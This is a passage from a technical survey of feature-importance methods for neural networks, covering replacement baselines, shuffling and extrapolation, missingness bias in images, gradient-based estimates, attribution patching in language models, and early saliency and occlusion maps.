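If the analyst fitted the model by least squares, the errors on the training data average to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. For any constant b, the middle term then averages to zero, and the mean squared error rises by w² times the average of (x − b)². That average is the variance of x plus the squared distance between b and the mean of x, so the rise is smallest when b is the mean. Hooker and Mentch prove the corresponding results for shuffling and, when the features depend on each other linearly, for conditional replacement.

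| Replacement | Rise in mean squared error | Example: x spread evenly from 0 to 1, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | w² · (variance + mean²) | 0.333 |
| Average | w² · variance | 0.083 |
| Added noise with variance s² | w² · s² | 0.010 if s = 0.1 |
| Value from a random example | 2 · w² · variance | 0.167 |
| Value that the other features make likely | 2 · w² · variance that remains once the others are known | 0.033 if another feature has a correlation of 0.9 with x |

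The last figure comes from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). In a linear model, averaging and shuffling always give the same ranking, because one score is exactly twice the other. Using zero can give a different ranking, since it raises the scores of features whose mean is far from zero. Conditional replacement can too, since it lowers the scores of features that the others predict well.

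### Inputs unlike any in the training data

All of these methods run the network on inputs that nobody observed. Training constrains a network's output only near the training examples. Elsewhere the output depends on how the network extrapolates, so a large change after a replacement may occur more because the new input is unusual than because the network uses the feature on real inputs. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose features include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

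Hooker and Mentch tested the problem on data where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for each of x1 to x5 and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x6 to x10. They trained random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 examples. When the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked both above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same weight, and often above x9 as well. Linear regression kept the correct order.

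A smaller experiment shows why this can happen in neural networks. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data in which the outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 had no effect on it but was correlated with x1 at 0.9. The networks' outputs varied much more in the corners where one feature was high and the other low, which held almost no training data. Shuffling moves many examples into those corners, where the networks' arbitrary fluctuations add to the apparent importance of both features.

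Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature experiment in 2026 with different software and got a different result for neural networks. Their networks, which explained about 99% of the variance in new data, gave x1 and x2 shuffling scores close to those found when the features were independent. The scores rose only for random forests. Shuffling therefore does not always mislead when features are correlated. A network that has learned the weighted sum well enough to extrapolate it into the empty corners will still give sensible scores, but the analyst can't tell whether a network has done so from its accuracy on ordinary data alone.

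Extrapolation can cause very large errors. Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted models to 506 records of house values in the Boston area, including a linear regression with products of pairs of features. Shuffling the variable ZN, which describes residential zoning, raised the regression's mean squared error by about 220. The house values have a variance of about 84, so the model with a shuffled ZN was much worse than guessing the average value for every house. Borgonovo and colleagues then predicted each feature from the others, shuffled only the part that the prediction missed, and worked on a transformed scale that kept every new value within the observed range. With this restricted shuffling, the increase in error for ZN fell from about 220 to 0.72.

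The ranking was more stable in their neural network for the same data, where access to highways and the property tax rate came first under both kinds of shuffling. But unrestricted shuffling gave highway access a score roughly four times as high as restricted shuffling did.

Some of that factor of four would appear even in a model that extrapolated perfectly, so it doesn't measure the size of the extrapolation error. In the table for linear models, the score falls from 0.167 with a random replacement to 0.033 with a conditional one, and a linear model with the correct weights makes no extrapolation error at all. The score falls because a feature that closely follows another can vary little once the other is fixed. The same ambiguity affects *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for scores that extrapolation has inflated. In its simulations, correlated features had much higher shuffling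 scores than conditional ones, while independent features had similar scores on both. The gap is a useful warning, but it doesn't separate bad extrapolation from the ordinary effect of correlation. For the Boston regression, the case for extrapolation error is stronger because Borgonovo and colleagues also plotted the predictions, and free shuffling of ZN produced a long tail of extreme values that disappeared when the shuffling was restricted.

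Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional replacement or retraining over unrestricted shuffling. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, reply that understating the importance of correlated features is just as serious. Their method compares the model's outputs at the two ends of a short interval around a feature's real value, then adds up the differences along paths through the data. Each step stays close to real examples, and correlation does not shrink the total. They report that their scores agree with shuffling when the model extrapolates well and are more reliable when it extrapolates badly.

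Borgonovo and colleagues tried two simpler scores based on similar small steps. One of them gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5 despite the correlation. This is an error by the conditional values that Borgonovo and colleagues treat as the truth, but it is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard, since the five weights are equal. More data would not settle this, because the two groups want to measure different things. Zhu and Apley's target is better for determining what a trained network relies on, because a network that multiplies x1 by 1 relies on it just as much when x2 is correlated with x1. Conditional replacement measures what x1 adds to the information in the other features, which matters more to someone deciding whether to keep collecting x1.

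Even if the altered input is impossible, a nonzero change in output still shows that the network's function depends on the feature. But the analyst cannot conclude that the network uses the feature on the inputs it will receive in practice, or infer much from the size of the change about how it does so.

### Blacked-out patches and missingness bias

The problem is easier to see in images, where an analyst often replaces many pixels at once. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the name missingness bias to model errors caused by the replacement itself. They studied ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides filters across the whole image, so it cannot process an image with a hole in it. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded how the network's classifications changed.

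When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, that resemble the pattern of black squares more than the original pictures. Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, the predictions had largely lost any connection with the original class. A large removal score for a patch could therefore mean that the network relied on the patch, or that the black square replacing it resembled a feature of another class.

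Jain and colleagues compared this with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. A transformer can process a smaller set of tokens, so they left out the tokens for the removed patches. The transformer's prediction stayed the same until many more patches had been removed, and when it changed, the new prediction was usually a related class. Leaving out tokens comes close to removing an input without replacing it, but it works only with networks that accept a variable number of inputs, which the networks of the 1990s did not.

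The choice of replacement also affected explanations of single images. Jain and colleagues used LIME, an attribution method that switches regions of an image on and off, with eight baseline colours. For the ResNet, the most important regions under one colour matched those under another hardly more often than random selections would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens leaves no colour to choose, so the agreement doesn't show that they were right. Removing the top-ranked regions gave better evidence, since this changed the transformer's answers faster than removing random regions did, whereas for the ResNet random regions were about as effective. Integrated Gradients, a later attribution method that also needs a baseline, is similarly sensitive to colour.

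Jain and colleagues found that training on images with missing patches greatly reduced the ResNet's problem, but this produces a different network from the one under study. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that such retraining is often unnecessary. They leave the network unchanged and add a linear correction to its output scores, trained so that the corrected prediction for an input with missing parts matches the network's prediction for the complete input. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as methods that require more computation. Replacing features with their averages, as they did for the tables, also causes the bias, so it is not confined to black pixels.

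Their result suggests that much of the bias is a systematic shift towards certain classes. But the correction has two weaknesses for finding out what a network relies on. First, it is trained to give the answer for the complete input even when the missing parts contained the evidence for that answer, so it may hide some of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Second, the scores describe the network together with its correction. In a network with a single output, a linear correction that preserves the direction of the output cannot change the order of the removal scores within one example, because it applies the same rule to every altered output. It can help with rankings only when there are several outputs to combine.

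Sridhar and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the share of features removed. Replacing one input at a time, as Moody and Utans did, should therefore cause less bias than blacking out half an image, although it still alters one of the bond-rating network's ten input ratios.

The best replacement would be the same example as it would have looked without the feature. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, come close to this with images that researchers had assembled from separate parts, such as a bird pasted onto a background of land or water. They can replace the background without changing the bird. They measure a removal score with these matched pairs and keep only the pairs with a large enough score and no obvious traces of editing.

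Wang and Lu's title, which states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", refers to removing a cue from the network's internal values. They run the network on the original image, then replace the internal values at the cue's location, at one layer, with those from the run without the cue. In early layers this reverses most of the cue's effect on the output. In later layers it often does not, because the cue's influence has already spread to other locations. A removal score changes the input and reruns the whole network, so no trace of the original cue remains in the internal values and the title's claim does not apply. The matched images, with and without the cue, are more relevant here than the persistence, but they exist only because someone built them from known parts. No matched version exists for a patient's blood test, because nobody knows what the other results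 would have been if that one had been different.

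## The derivative as a substitute for removal

Removing features one at a time requires an extra run of the network and a baseline for each feature. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features at once, without a baseline. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives an estimate of the removal score. Mozer and Smolensky proposed both the exact removal measure and a derivative to replace it in the same early paper.

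They used the derivative to save computation, because they wanted to repeat the calculation each time they trimmed a unit. They also had in mind training sets that keep changing or that the experimenter does not fully know.

### A gate on every unit

Mozer and Smolensky put an imaginary gate on each unit, a coefficient αi that multiplies the unit's activity before it travels on. A unit j in the next layer then computes

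oj = g(Σi wji · αi · oi)

where oi is the activity of unit i, wji is the weight from i to j, and g is the activation function. With αi = 1 the unit works normally, and with αi = 0 it has no effect on the rest of the network. If E(α) is the network's error as a function of one unit's gate, the unit's relevance is E(0) − E(1). The estimate follows in three steps:

1. Take the slope of the error at the open gate, E′(1). It gives the rate at which the error changes as the gate begins to close.
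2. Assume that the error keeps changing at this rate until the gate is shut. The gate moves by −1, so E(0) ≈ E(1) − E′(1), and the relevance is approximately −E′(1).
3. The rest of the network receives only the product u = α·o. By the chain rule, E′(α) = o · ∂E/∂u. At the open gate u is just o, so E′(1) = o · ∂E/∂o.

The estimated relevance is therefore the negative of the unit's activity times the derivative of the error with respect to that activity. Every gate stays at 1, so the network doesn't need actual gates. A procedure much like ordinary backpropagation computes the derivatives.

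For an input unit, the activity is the feature's value. The same steps applied to the output instead of the error give

f(x) − f(x with feature i set to 0) ≈ xi · ∂f/∂xi

Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, worked out Mozer and Smolensky's derivative for input features and found that it multiplies each example's gradient by the feature's value. This product is now called gradient times input.

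The estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. If the output is a smooth function of the feature, the full statement is

removal score = xi · ∂f/∂xi − ½ · xi² · ∂²f/∂xi²

with the second derivative taken at some point between 0 and xi. The estimate is exact if the output follows a straight line as the feature moves from its value to zero. Networks built from max(0, ·) have corners where no second derivative exists, but a simpler rule covers them too. The removal score equals the feature's value times the *average* slope between zero and that value, whereas gradient times input uses the slope at the value itself.

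The small network from earlier shows the difference at the input (1, 1, 1).

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient times input | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

As x1 falls from 1 to 0.5, the output falls at a rate of 2. At 0.5, h1 shuts off, and lowering x1 further to zero doesn't change the output. The average slope is 1, half the slope at the starting point, so the estimate is twice the true effect. For x2 and x3, the slope is constant all the way to zero, so the estimate is exact. The error for x1 changes the ranking, since x1 ties with x3 in the estimates but with x2 in the true effects.

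A baseline closer to the input can make the estimate more accurate. For a baseline bi, the estimate becomes (xi − bi) · ∂f/∂xi. With every baseline at 0.5, this gives 1, 0.5 and 1, which exactly match the removal scores for that baseline because moving any one feature to 0.5 crosses no corner of f.

The estimate can also miss a feature altogether. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 0. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the removal score is 1. Networks often behave like this when the input contains ample evidence for their answer, because the output stays the same until most of that evidence is removed.

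Gradient times input can even have the wrong sign. In the small network with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, the output falls from 2 to 1 as x2 rises from 0 to 1, and then rises again. At x2 = 1.5, the output is 1.5 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 1.5. This suggests that removing x2 would lower the output by 1.5, but removing it raises the output to 2, so the removal score is −0.5.

For the question of reliance, a zero from either measure does not rule out a large value from the other.

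### What the estimate found in 1988

Mozer and Smolensky compared exact and estimated relevance on the four-input task in which input A alone was enough. The exact relevance of A was 5.36, and the estimate was 0.46. For B, C and D, the exact values were below 0.1, and the estimates were −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02.

Mozer and Smolensky described the two profiles as qualitatively identical, and they were right for the purpose of choosing which inputs to trim, because both profiles single out A. But the estimate for A is about a twelfth of the true figure. The estimate also wrongly ranks B below D and gives B a negative score, which would mean that the network does better without B, when the exact measure found that it does very slightly worse. These errors for B matter little because the values are so near zero, but the underestimate for A is harder to dismiss because A is the one input that matters.

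Saturation probably accounts for most of the underestimate. Suppose the activation function was the logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to 1, A is 1, and the other inputs and the bias cancel out. With A's average weight of 3.15, the hidden unit's activity is 0.92, and removing A takes it to 0. The slope before removal is only 0.079, so the estimated change is 3.15 times 0.079, or 0.25, instead of 0.92. The output unit also has a flat region, which shrinks the estimate further.

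A different problem appeared in the task with a rule and an exception, where the output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). The estimates quoted earlier, 1.49 for the hidden unit that learned the rule and 0.17 for the one that learned the exception, come from the linear error, the sum of |target − output|. With the usual squared error, the estimates were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which wrongly ranks the exception unit higher.

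The derivative of a squared error contains the factor 2·(target − output), so a pattern with a remaining error of 0.1 counts ten times as much as one with an error of 0.01. The network always learned the exception last, so this pattern had the largest remaining error and outweighed the 15 patterns that the rule unit handled. The derivative of the linear error does not contain this factor.

The squared error causes problems beyond this example. A unit's signal reaches the next layer only through the products of its gate, its activity and its outgoing weights, so closing the gate slightly changes the error exactly as much as shrinking all those weights by the same proportion. At a minimum of the training error, no small change in the weights alters the error to first order. Once training has fully converged, every gate's derivative, summed over the training set, is therefore zero, however much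 the network needs the unit. Mozer and Smolensky stopped training when the outputs were within a margin of their targets, so their derivatives were not quite zero, but these small values mostly reflected which patterns the network had learned last.

They therefore trained the weights on the squared error and measured relevance with the linear one, which required a separate backward pass for each. The derivative also fluctuated strongly during training, so they smoothed it by adding 0.8 of the previous estimate to 0.2 of the new value. Neither change corrects for the flat regions of the activation functions, which is why A's relevance was so low even with the linear error.

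### Trimming with an imperfect estimate

Trimming a network only requires ranking the least relevant unit last. Mozer and Smolensky applied the trimming procedure from their train experiment to hidden units as well as inputs. They preferred removing units to adding to the error a penalty that makes superfluous weights decay, partly because they found it tricky to balance the penalty against the error.

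They tried it on a multiplexor, a task in which two of six binary inputs determine which of the other four the network must copy to its output. Networks that had four hidden units from the start failed to learn the task within 1,000 passes through the data in 17 of 100 runs. Networks that began with eight hidden units and lost four never failed, and they needed fewer passes in total (a median of 45, compared with 52).

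In a second test, networks had to memorise 20 random pairings of inputs and outputs. Networks that started with two hidden units failed in 17% of runs, compared with 8.3% for networks trimmed from six units to two. The trimmed networks failed less often on nine of the ten sets of pairings, but on the remaining set they failed in 55% of runs, compared with 38% for the untrimmed networks.

These results are weaker evidence for the relevance estimate than they seem. Starting with spare units makes learning easier regardless of which units are removed later, and Mozer and Smolensky do not report a comparison with random removal for these two tasks. They report that removing a hidden unit often left performance acceptable even before retraining, and a rough estimate is good enough for a network like that. The train problem is a stricter test, because removing inputs at random would have left a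 sufficient pair only 9.5% of the time.

Later work on pruning gave some evidence that the estimate is accurate. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) cites a study by Segee and Carter in which a unit's estimated relevance was a good predictor of how much the error rose when the unit's largest weight was deleted. However, deleting one weight is a smaller change than removing a whole unit.

Optimal Brain Damage, which Moody and Utans later used on their bond-rating network, deals with the vanishing derivative in another way. Yann Le Cun and colleagues accepted that the first-order term is close to zero in a trained network and used the next term of the Taylor expansion. The estimated rise in error from deleting a weight w is

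½ · h · w²

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The formula ignores interactions between weights. Optimal Brain Surgeon includes them and adjusts the remaining weights at the same time, but it requires a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to about 449,000 entries for a network with 671 weights.

Reed and Marks object that both techniques rely on an expansion that is accurate for small changes, while deleting a weight may be a large one. They tested Optimal Brain Damage on a network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 10 outputs that had learned to reproduce its input. At first, deleting weights with low scores raised the error only slightly. After some pruning, the scores matched the actual rise in error less closely, even when they retrained the network and recomputed the scores, and deleting some low-scoring weights did much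 more damage than deleting others with higher scores. The approximation is adequate only when the network has spare capacity. The same objection applies to gradient times input, which keeps even less of the expansion.

### Gradients as importance scores in their own right

Other researchers in the 1990s used the gradient itself as the importance score, without multiplying it by the feature's value or claiming to estimate the effect of removing the feature. A plain gradient instead measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a feature, whatever the feature's current value.

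A change of units affects the gradient and gradient times input differently. Switching from Celsius to kelvin moves zero, which changes gradient times input and removal scores but not the gradient. Switching a length from metres to centimetres divides the gradient by 100 but doesn't change gradient times input. Users of plain gradients therefore have to put the features on a common scale first, for instance by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, which multiplies its gradient by that standard deviation.

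Dennis Ruck and colleagues proposed an influential score of this kind in 1990. It adds up the absolute value of the gradient over all the network's outputs and over many input points. Ideally those points would form a grid covering every combination of feature values, but with ten features and ten values each, the grid would have 10 billion points. They instead took each training example and moved one feature at a time through its range, leaving the others at their real values. With 300 examples, this needs only 30,000 points.

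Steppe, who had Ruck on her dissertation committee, simplified the score further by using only the real examples, which reduces the 30,000 points to 300. This can change the score when two classes are well separated, because the network's output then changes most steeply in the gap between them, where there are no examples. Only Ruck's sampling can reach into that gap, so the same network can get a high score from Ruck's method and a low score from Steppe's.

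Steppe found that the ratio between two features' scores was nevertheless almost the same wherever she measured it. In her first demonstration, the ratio had to be constant because the network had only one hidden unit. Each feature's gradient was its weight into that unit times a factor common to all features, which cancels in the ratio. A second test, on a network with four hidden units, is more informative. The task was to tell military vehicles from other objects in sensor images, using nine features such as an object's brightness and length-to-width ratio. The highest-ranked feature scored 4.54 times as much as the lowest with Ruck's points, 4.56 times with random points and 4.53 times with the real examples.

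She then computed Mozer and Smolensky's score on the same task, averaging the sizes of the products over 30 networks trained from different starting weights. It ranked the features quite differently from the plain gradients, but much like a score based on Optimal Brain Damage. These two scores gave six of the nine features the same rank, including the first and the last. The first feature was about 10 times as important as the last by Mozer and Smolensky's score, and about 60 times as important by the Optimal Brain Damage score. By the plain gradients, that first feature scored slightly lower than the last, with a ratio between 0.82 and 0.89.

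As Steppe computed it, Mozer and Smolensky's score differs from her plain gradient score only in being multiplied by the feature's value, so any difference in the results must come from the values. If two features have equal gradients and typical values of 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying by the values makes their scores differ ninefold. Whether this difference is meaningful depends on zero being a sensible baseline for both features, a problem that removal scores already had. The gradient score needs no baseline, but it does not estimate the effect of removing a feature.

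Steppe also removed features in the order given by each score and retrained the network. With any of the scores, she could drop one to three of the nine features with little or no loss of accuracy. The scores can therefore agree on which features are expendable even when they disagree sharply about which feature matters most.

Gradients and weights are related too. In a network with one hidden layer and logistic units, the gradient of an output z with respect to feature i is

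∂z/∂xi = z(1 − z) · Σj vj · hj(1 − hj) · wij

where wij is the weight from the feature to hidden unit j, hj is that unit's activity and vj is its weight to the output. The factors z(1 − z) and hj(1 − hj) can never exceed ¼. Small weights out of a feature therefore guarantee a small gradient, but large weights do not guarantee a large one. Steppe derived a bound of this kind, and *Feature Saliency Measures*, which she later wrote with Kenneth Bauer, presents several such relationships between the two families of scores. On the vehicle images, scores based on weights separated the same two features by a factor of 3.2 to 3.5, compared with about 4.5 for gradients.

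None of these scores has a natural cutoff below which a feature is irrelevant. Lisa Belue and Bauer supplied one by adding a pure noise feature to the data. They trained the network many times, computed the scores each time, and kept only the features whose average score was clearly higher than the noise feature's. The procedure shows whether networks of this kind respond more to a feature than to noise on average, but any single network may differ.

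A gradient can be calculated without differentiating the network. Casimir Klimasauskas moved a feature slightly up and slightly down, ran the network on both altered inputs and divided the difference in output by the distance between the inputs. In the small network at (1, 1, 1), setting x1 to 1.1 and 0.9 gives outputs of 3.2 and 2.8, and 0.4 divided by 0.2 is 2, the exact gradient. Removal and differentiation therefore both compare two outputs, removal over a long step and differentiation over a very short one. Paul Werbos, whom Steppe also cites, recommended exact derivatives as easier and more accurate.

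### Summarising gradients over a data set

The method produces one gradient per feature per example, and most later work on it concerns how to summarize these gradients. In their article on the NeuralSens package, Pizarroso and colleagues use three summaries for each feature: the mean of the gradients, their standard deviation, and the square root of their mean square. They credit the last to Jacek Zurada and colleagues in 1994 and to Yeh and Cheng in 2010.

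In the small network, the effects of x2 at the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0) cancel, so their mean is 0, while their standard deviation and root mean square are both 1. The nonzero standard deviation shows that the effect varies between inputs, which indicates a nonlinear relationship.

Accuracy at the data points does not directly limit a network's slopes, so two accurate networks can have different derivatives. Adding the small, fast wave 0.01·sin(1000x) to a network's output changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it can change the gradient by as much as 10. Trained networks are usually smoother than that, but Pizarroso and colleagues go too far when they argue that the derivatives depend only on how well the network predicts, so that any sufficiently accurate network will give the same ones.

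In a successor to this work, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, point out that earlier papers had not justified their choice of summary. They also note that a feature with a strong effect in one small region can look unimportant on average. Their solution is to compute a whole family of averages,

Mα = ( (1/N) · Σn |∂f/∂xi at example n|^α )^(1/α)

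for every α from 1 upwards. With α = 1 this is the average size of the gradient, with α = 2 it is the root mean square, and as α grows without limit it approaches the largest gradient in the data. Each average has a justification of its own. Shift the feature slightly in every example, and compare the overall size of the shifts with the overall size of the resulting changes in output. The averages correspond, up to a constant factor, to the largest possible ratio of change to shift under different definitions of overall size.

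Suppose one feature has a gradient of 1 in all 100 examples, and another has a gradient of 5 in two examples and 0 in the rest.

| α | Steady feature | Rare but strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 1 | 5 |

The rare feature overtakes the steady one at an α of about 2.4. A steeply rising curve therefore suggests that the average obscures much higher sensitivity on some examples, although it does not identify them. At high α, the result may depend on one unusual example.

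No summary of the gradients can recover information that the gradients lack. Pizarroso and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that a feature has no relationship with the output if the mean and standard deviation of its gradients are both near zero. The rule fails for the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) when every example has x above 1. All the gradients and every point on the curve are then zero, yet setting x to zero changes the output by 1. Gradient maps of images have the same limitation because they display the same quantity for each pixel.

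### Attribution patching in language models

The computation needed to score units by removal, already a problem for Mozer and Smolensky, is much greater for language models because they have many more internal units. Researchers often study these units by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, then copy a unit's activity from one run into the other and record how the output changes. The change is a removal score for that unit, with its activity on the other prompt as the baseline, and measuring it takes a separate run for every unit.

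Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the change as

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the unit's activity on the first prompt, a′ is its activity on the second, and L is the output of interest. Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every unit in the model. If a′ is zero, this is the derivative at Mozer and Smolensky's open gate, applied to an output instead of an error. The formulas match, but a match does not show that the later method descends from the earlier one.

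The estimate is subject to the same errors. Suppose that the small network passes its final sum of 3 through the logistic function. Setting h1 to zero lowers the probability by 0.07, but the estimate is 0.05. Setting h2 to zero lowers it by 0.22, but the estimate is 0.09. Both estimates would be exact for the sum itself, because it is linear in the hidden units. A researcher can therefore avoid this error by measuring the output before the final squashing function, but errors from earlier in the model remain.

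In 2024, János Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching and found two reasons why attribution patching overlooks important units. The first is saturation in the attention mechanism, which sets how much each token draws on the others. When nearly all the attention is already on one token, the slope is close to zero, even though a full replacement would redirect the attention. The second is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. If the two nearly offset each other, a small error in either can make the estimated total close to zero.

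Kramár and colleagues' modified method recalculates the attention step exactly and repeats the backward pass, leaving out one layer's contribution each time. This takes more computation than the plain estimate but far less than patching every unit. A common way to save computation is to rank all the units by the estimate and patch only the highest-ranked ones exactly. This corrects scores that are too high but misses important units whose estimates are near zero, so Kramár and colleagues also proposed a way to bound the probability that such units remain undetected.

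## From rankings of variables to saliency maps of single images

Most of the scores from the 1990s were averaged over a data set and used to rank variables. This works for a table of blood tests, where each column means the same thing for every patient, but not for photographs. The pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show a dog's eye in one picture and the sky in the next, so its average importance would mostly reflect where photographers place their subjects. For photographs, it is more useful to ask which pixels mattered for the network's answer to one particular picture.

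The number of features grew as well. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing one of them usually has almost no effect on the output. Researchers also began to present the scores as pictures, which people could judge by eye, but a picture can look right for reasons unrelated to the network.

Baxt had already computed local scores for individual patients. But researchers in the 1990s mostly computed scores for single examples in order to average them, whereas in the later methods the score for a single example was the result.

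### Explaining one prediction at a time

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed explaining a classifier's answer for one example by comparing its predictions with and without knowledge of a feature's value. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, describe the difficulty with this. Strictly, the second prediction requires retraining the model for every choice of omitted features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoided retraining by averaging over the values the feature could have had:

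1. Run the model on the example and record the probability p(x) of the class in question.
2. Replace feature i with each of its possible values in turn, leave the other features alone, and record the probability each time.
3. Average these probabilities, weighting each value by how common it is in the data.
4. Compare p(x) with the average.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of disease with a certain symptom and 0.3 without it, and 5% of patients have the symptom. The average prediction is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. The symptom scores 0.9 − 0.33 = 0.57 if the patient has it, and its absence scores 0.3 − 0.33 = −0.03 if not. Setting the symptom to zero would instead give scores of 0.6 and 0, so only the averaging method gives an absent symptom a nonzero score. Each value it substitutes is possible, but, as with shuffling, the combination with the patient's other values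 may not be.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko made the comparison in step 4 using the difference in probability, in its logarithm, or in the logarithm of the odds (log-odds). The choice matters most when the prediction is nearly certain. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts about six times as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. If a network ends in a logistic function, the natural logarithm of the odds is the final sum before that function is applied, so the log-odds version avoids the flattening that complicated Baxt's results.

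The method needs 49 runs per example for 12 features that each take five values, but more than 2.5 million for 10,000 pixels that each take 256 values.

Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient instead. For a classifier with two classes, their explanation is the gradient of the predicted probability at the example, including the sign of each component. For classifiers that return only a label, they fitted a smooth classifier to imitate the original and took the smooth classifier's gradient.

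Their simplest demonstration used a classifier to distinguish the iris species *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica* by the lengths and widths of the flower's parts. The gradients indicated that *setosa* differs from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *virginica* in having larger ones. Averaging the signed gradients over the two species would partly cancel these effects.

The larger experiment used 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. Baehrens and colleagues described each compound by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurred in it, and trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 of the compounds. They ranked the substructures by their average gradient over the other 4,512. Of the ten substructures that chemists knew to cause mutations, nine ranked near the top, and the tenth occurred in few compounds. The five known to prevent mutations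 had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

The local scores showed an exception that this ranking could not. Epoxides, a group of substructures, generally make a compound more likely to cause mutations, and their gradients were positive in almost all compounds that contained them. In steroids, however, the gradients were just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not have their usual effect in steroids, but Baehrens and colleagues had not given the model this information. As with Andersson and colleagues' synthetic functions, this match supports the model and the explanation method together.

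Baehrens and colleagues also applied the method to 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten twos and eights. They displayed the gradients as pictures showing where ink would have to appear or disappear to turn one digit into the other. Moving the twos in that direction turned some, but not all, of them into eights. The classifier was a support vector machine that returned only labels, so they took the gradients from an imitation of it, which disagreed with it on 2% of the test images. Still, they had made pixel-by-pixel gradient pictures for individual images four years before the better-known ones appeared.

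Baehrens and colleagues also pointed out that the gradient is zero where the predicted probability peaks. They suggested using second derivatives there, which can identify the relevant feature but not the direction of its effect. If the probability is completely flat around the example, second derivatives don't work either.

### One backward pass, or a grey square

Two papers of late 2013 brought the local question to large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient. Their procedure for one image and one class is as follows:

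1. Run the network on the image and take its score for the class, before the step that turns the scores of all 1,000 classes into probabilities.
2. Run backpropagation from that score to the pixels, with the weights fixed. This gives the gradient for every colour value of every pixel.
3. Drop the signs, and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.
4. Display the results as an image.

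If a pixel's gradients for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, its brightness in the map is 0.5. The map shows that the score responds to this pixel, but not which colour produced that value or whether more of that colour would raise or lower the score. The method needs a single backward pass, however many pixels there are. For the published pictures, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

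Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. They used the gradient as the weight in a linear approximation near the image, and expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object. To test this, they entered an object-location contest using only the maps and a standard colour-segmentation program. The program estimated the object's colours from the brightest 5% of pixels in the map and the background's colours from the dimmest 30%, then separated the object from the background. They drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object.

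The boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images. An image counted as correct if any of five guesses had the right class and a well-fitting box. The winner, which had trained on images with the objects' positions marked, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the previous year had also used marked positions, and its error was 50.0%. The maps therefore contain a good deal of information about where objects are. The result is weaker evidence that the maps show what the network relies on, because the segmentation program helped produce the boxes, and because a map that correctly showed a network relying on the background would have done badly in the contest.

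Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network identifies an object from the object itself or from its surroundings. They used occlusion:

1. Cover part of the image with a grey square.
2. Run the network and record the probability of the correct class.
3. Move the square and repeat until it has covered every part of the image.
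4. Draw a map that gives, for each position of the square, the probability recorded there.

This is a removal score for a group of neighbouring pixels, with grey as the baseline. The dark areas on the map, where the probability is low, matter most. Zeiler and Fergus do not state the size of the square. A 224-pixel image would need 625 runs if a 32-pixel square moved eight pixels at a time, and 37,249 if it moved one pixel at a time.

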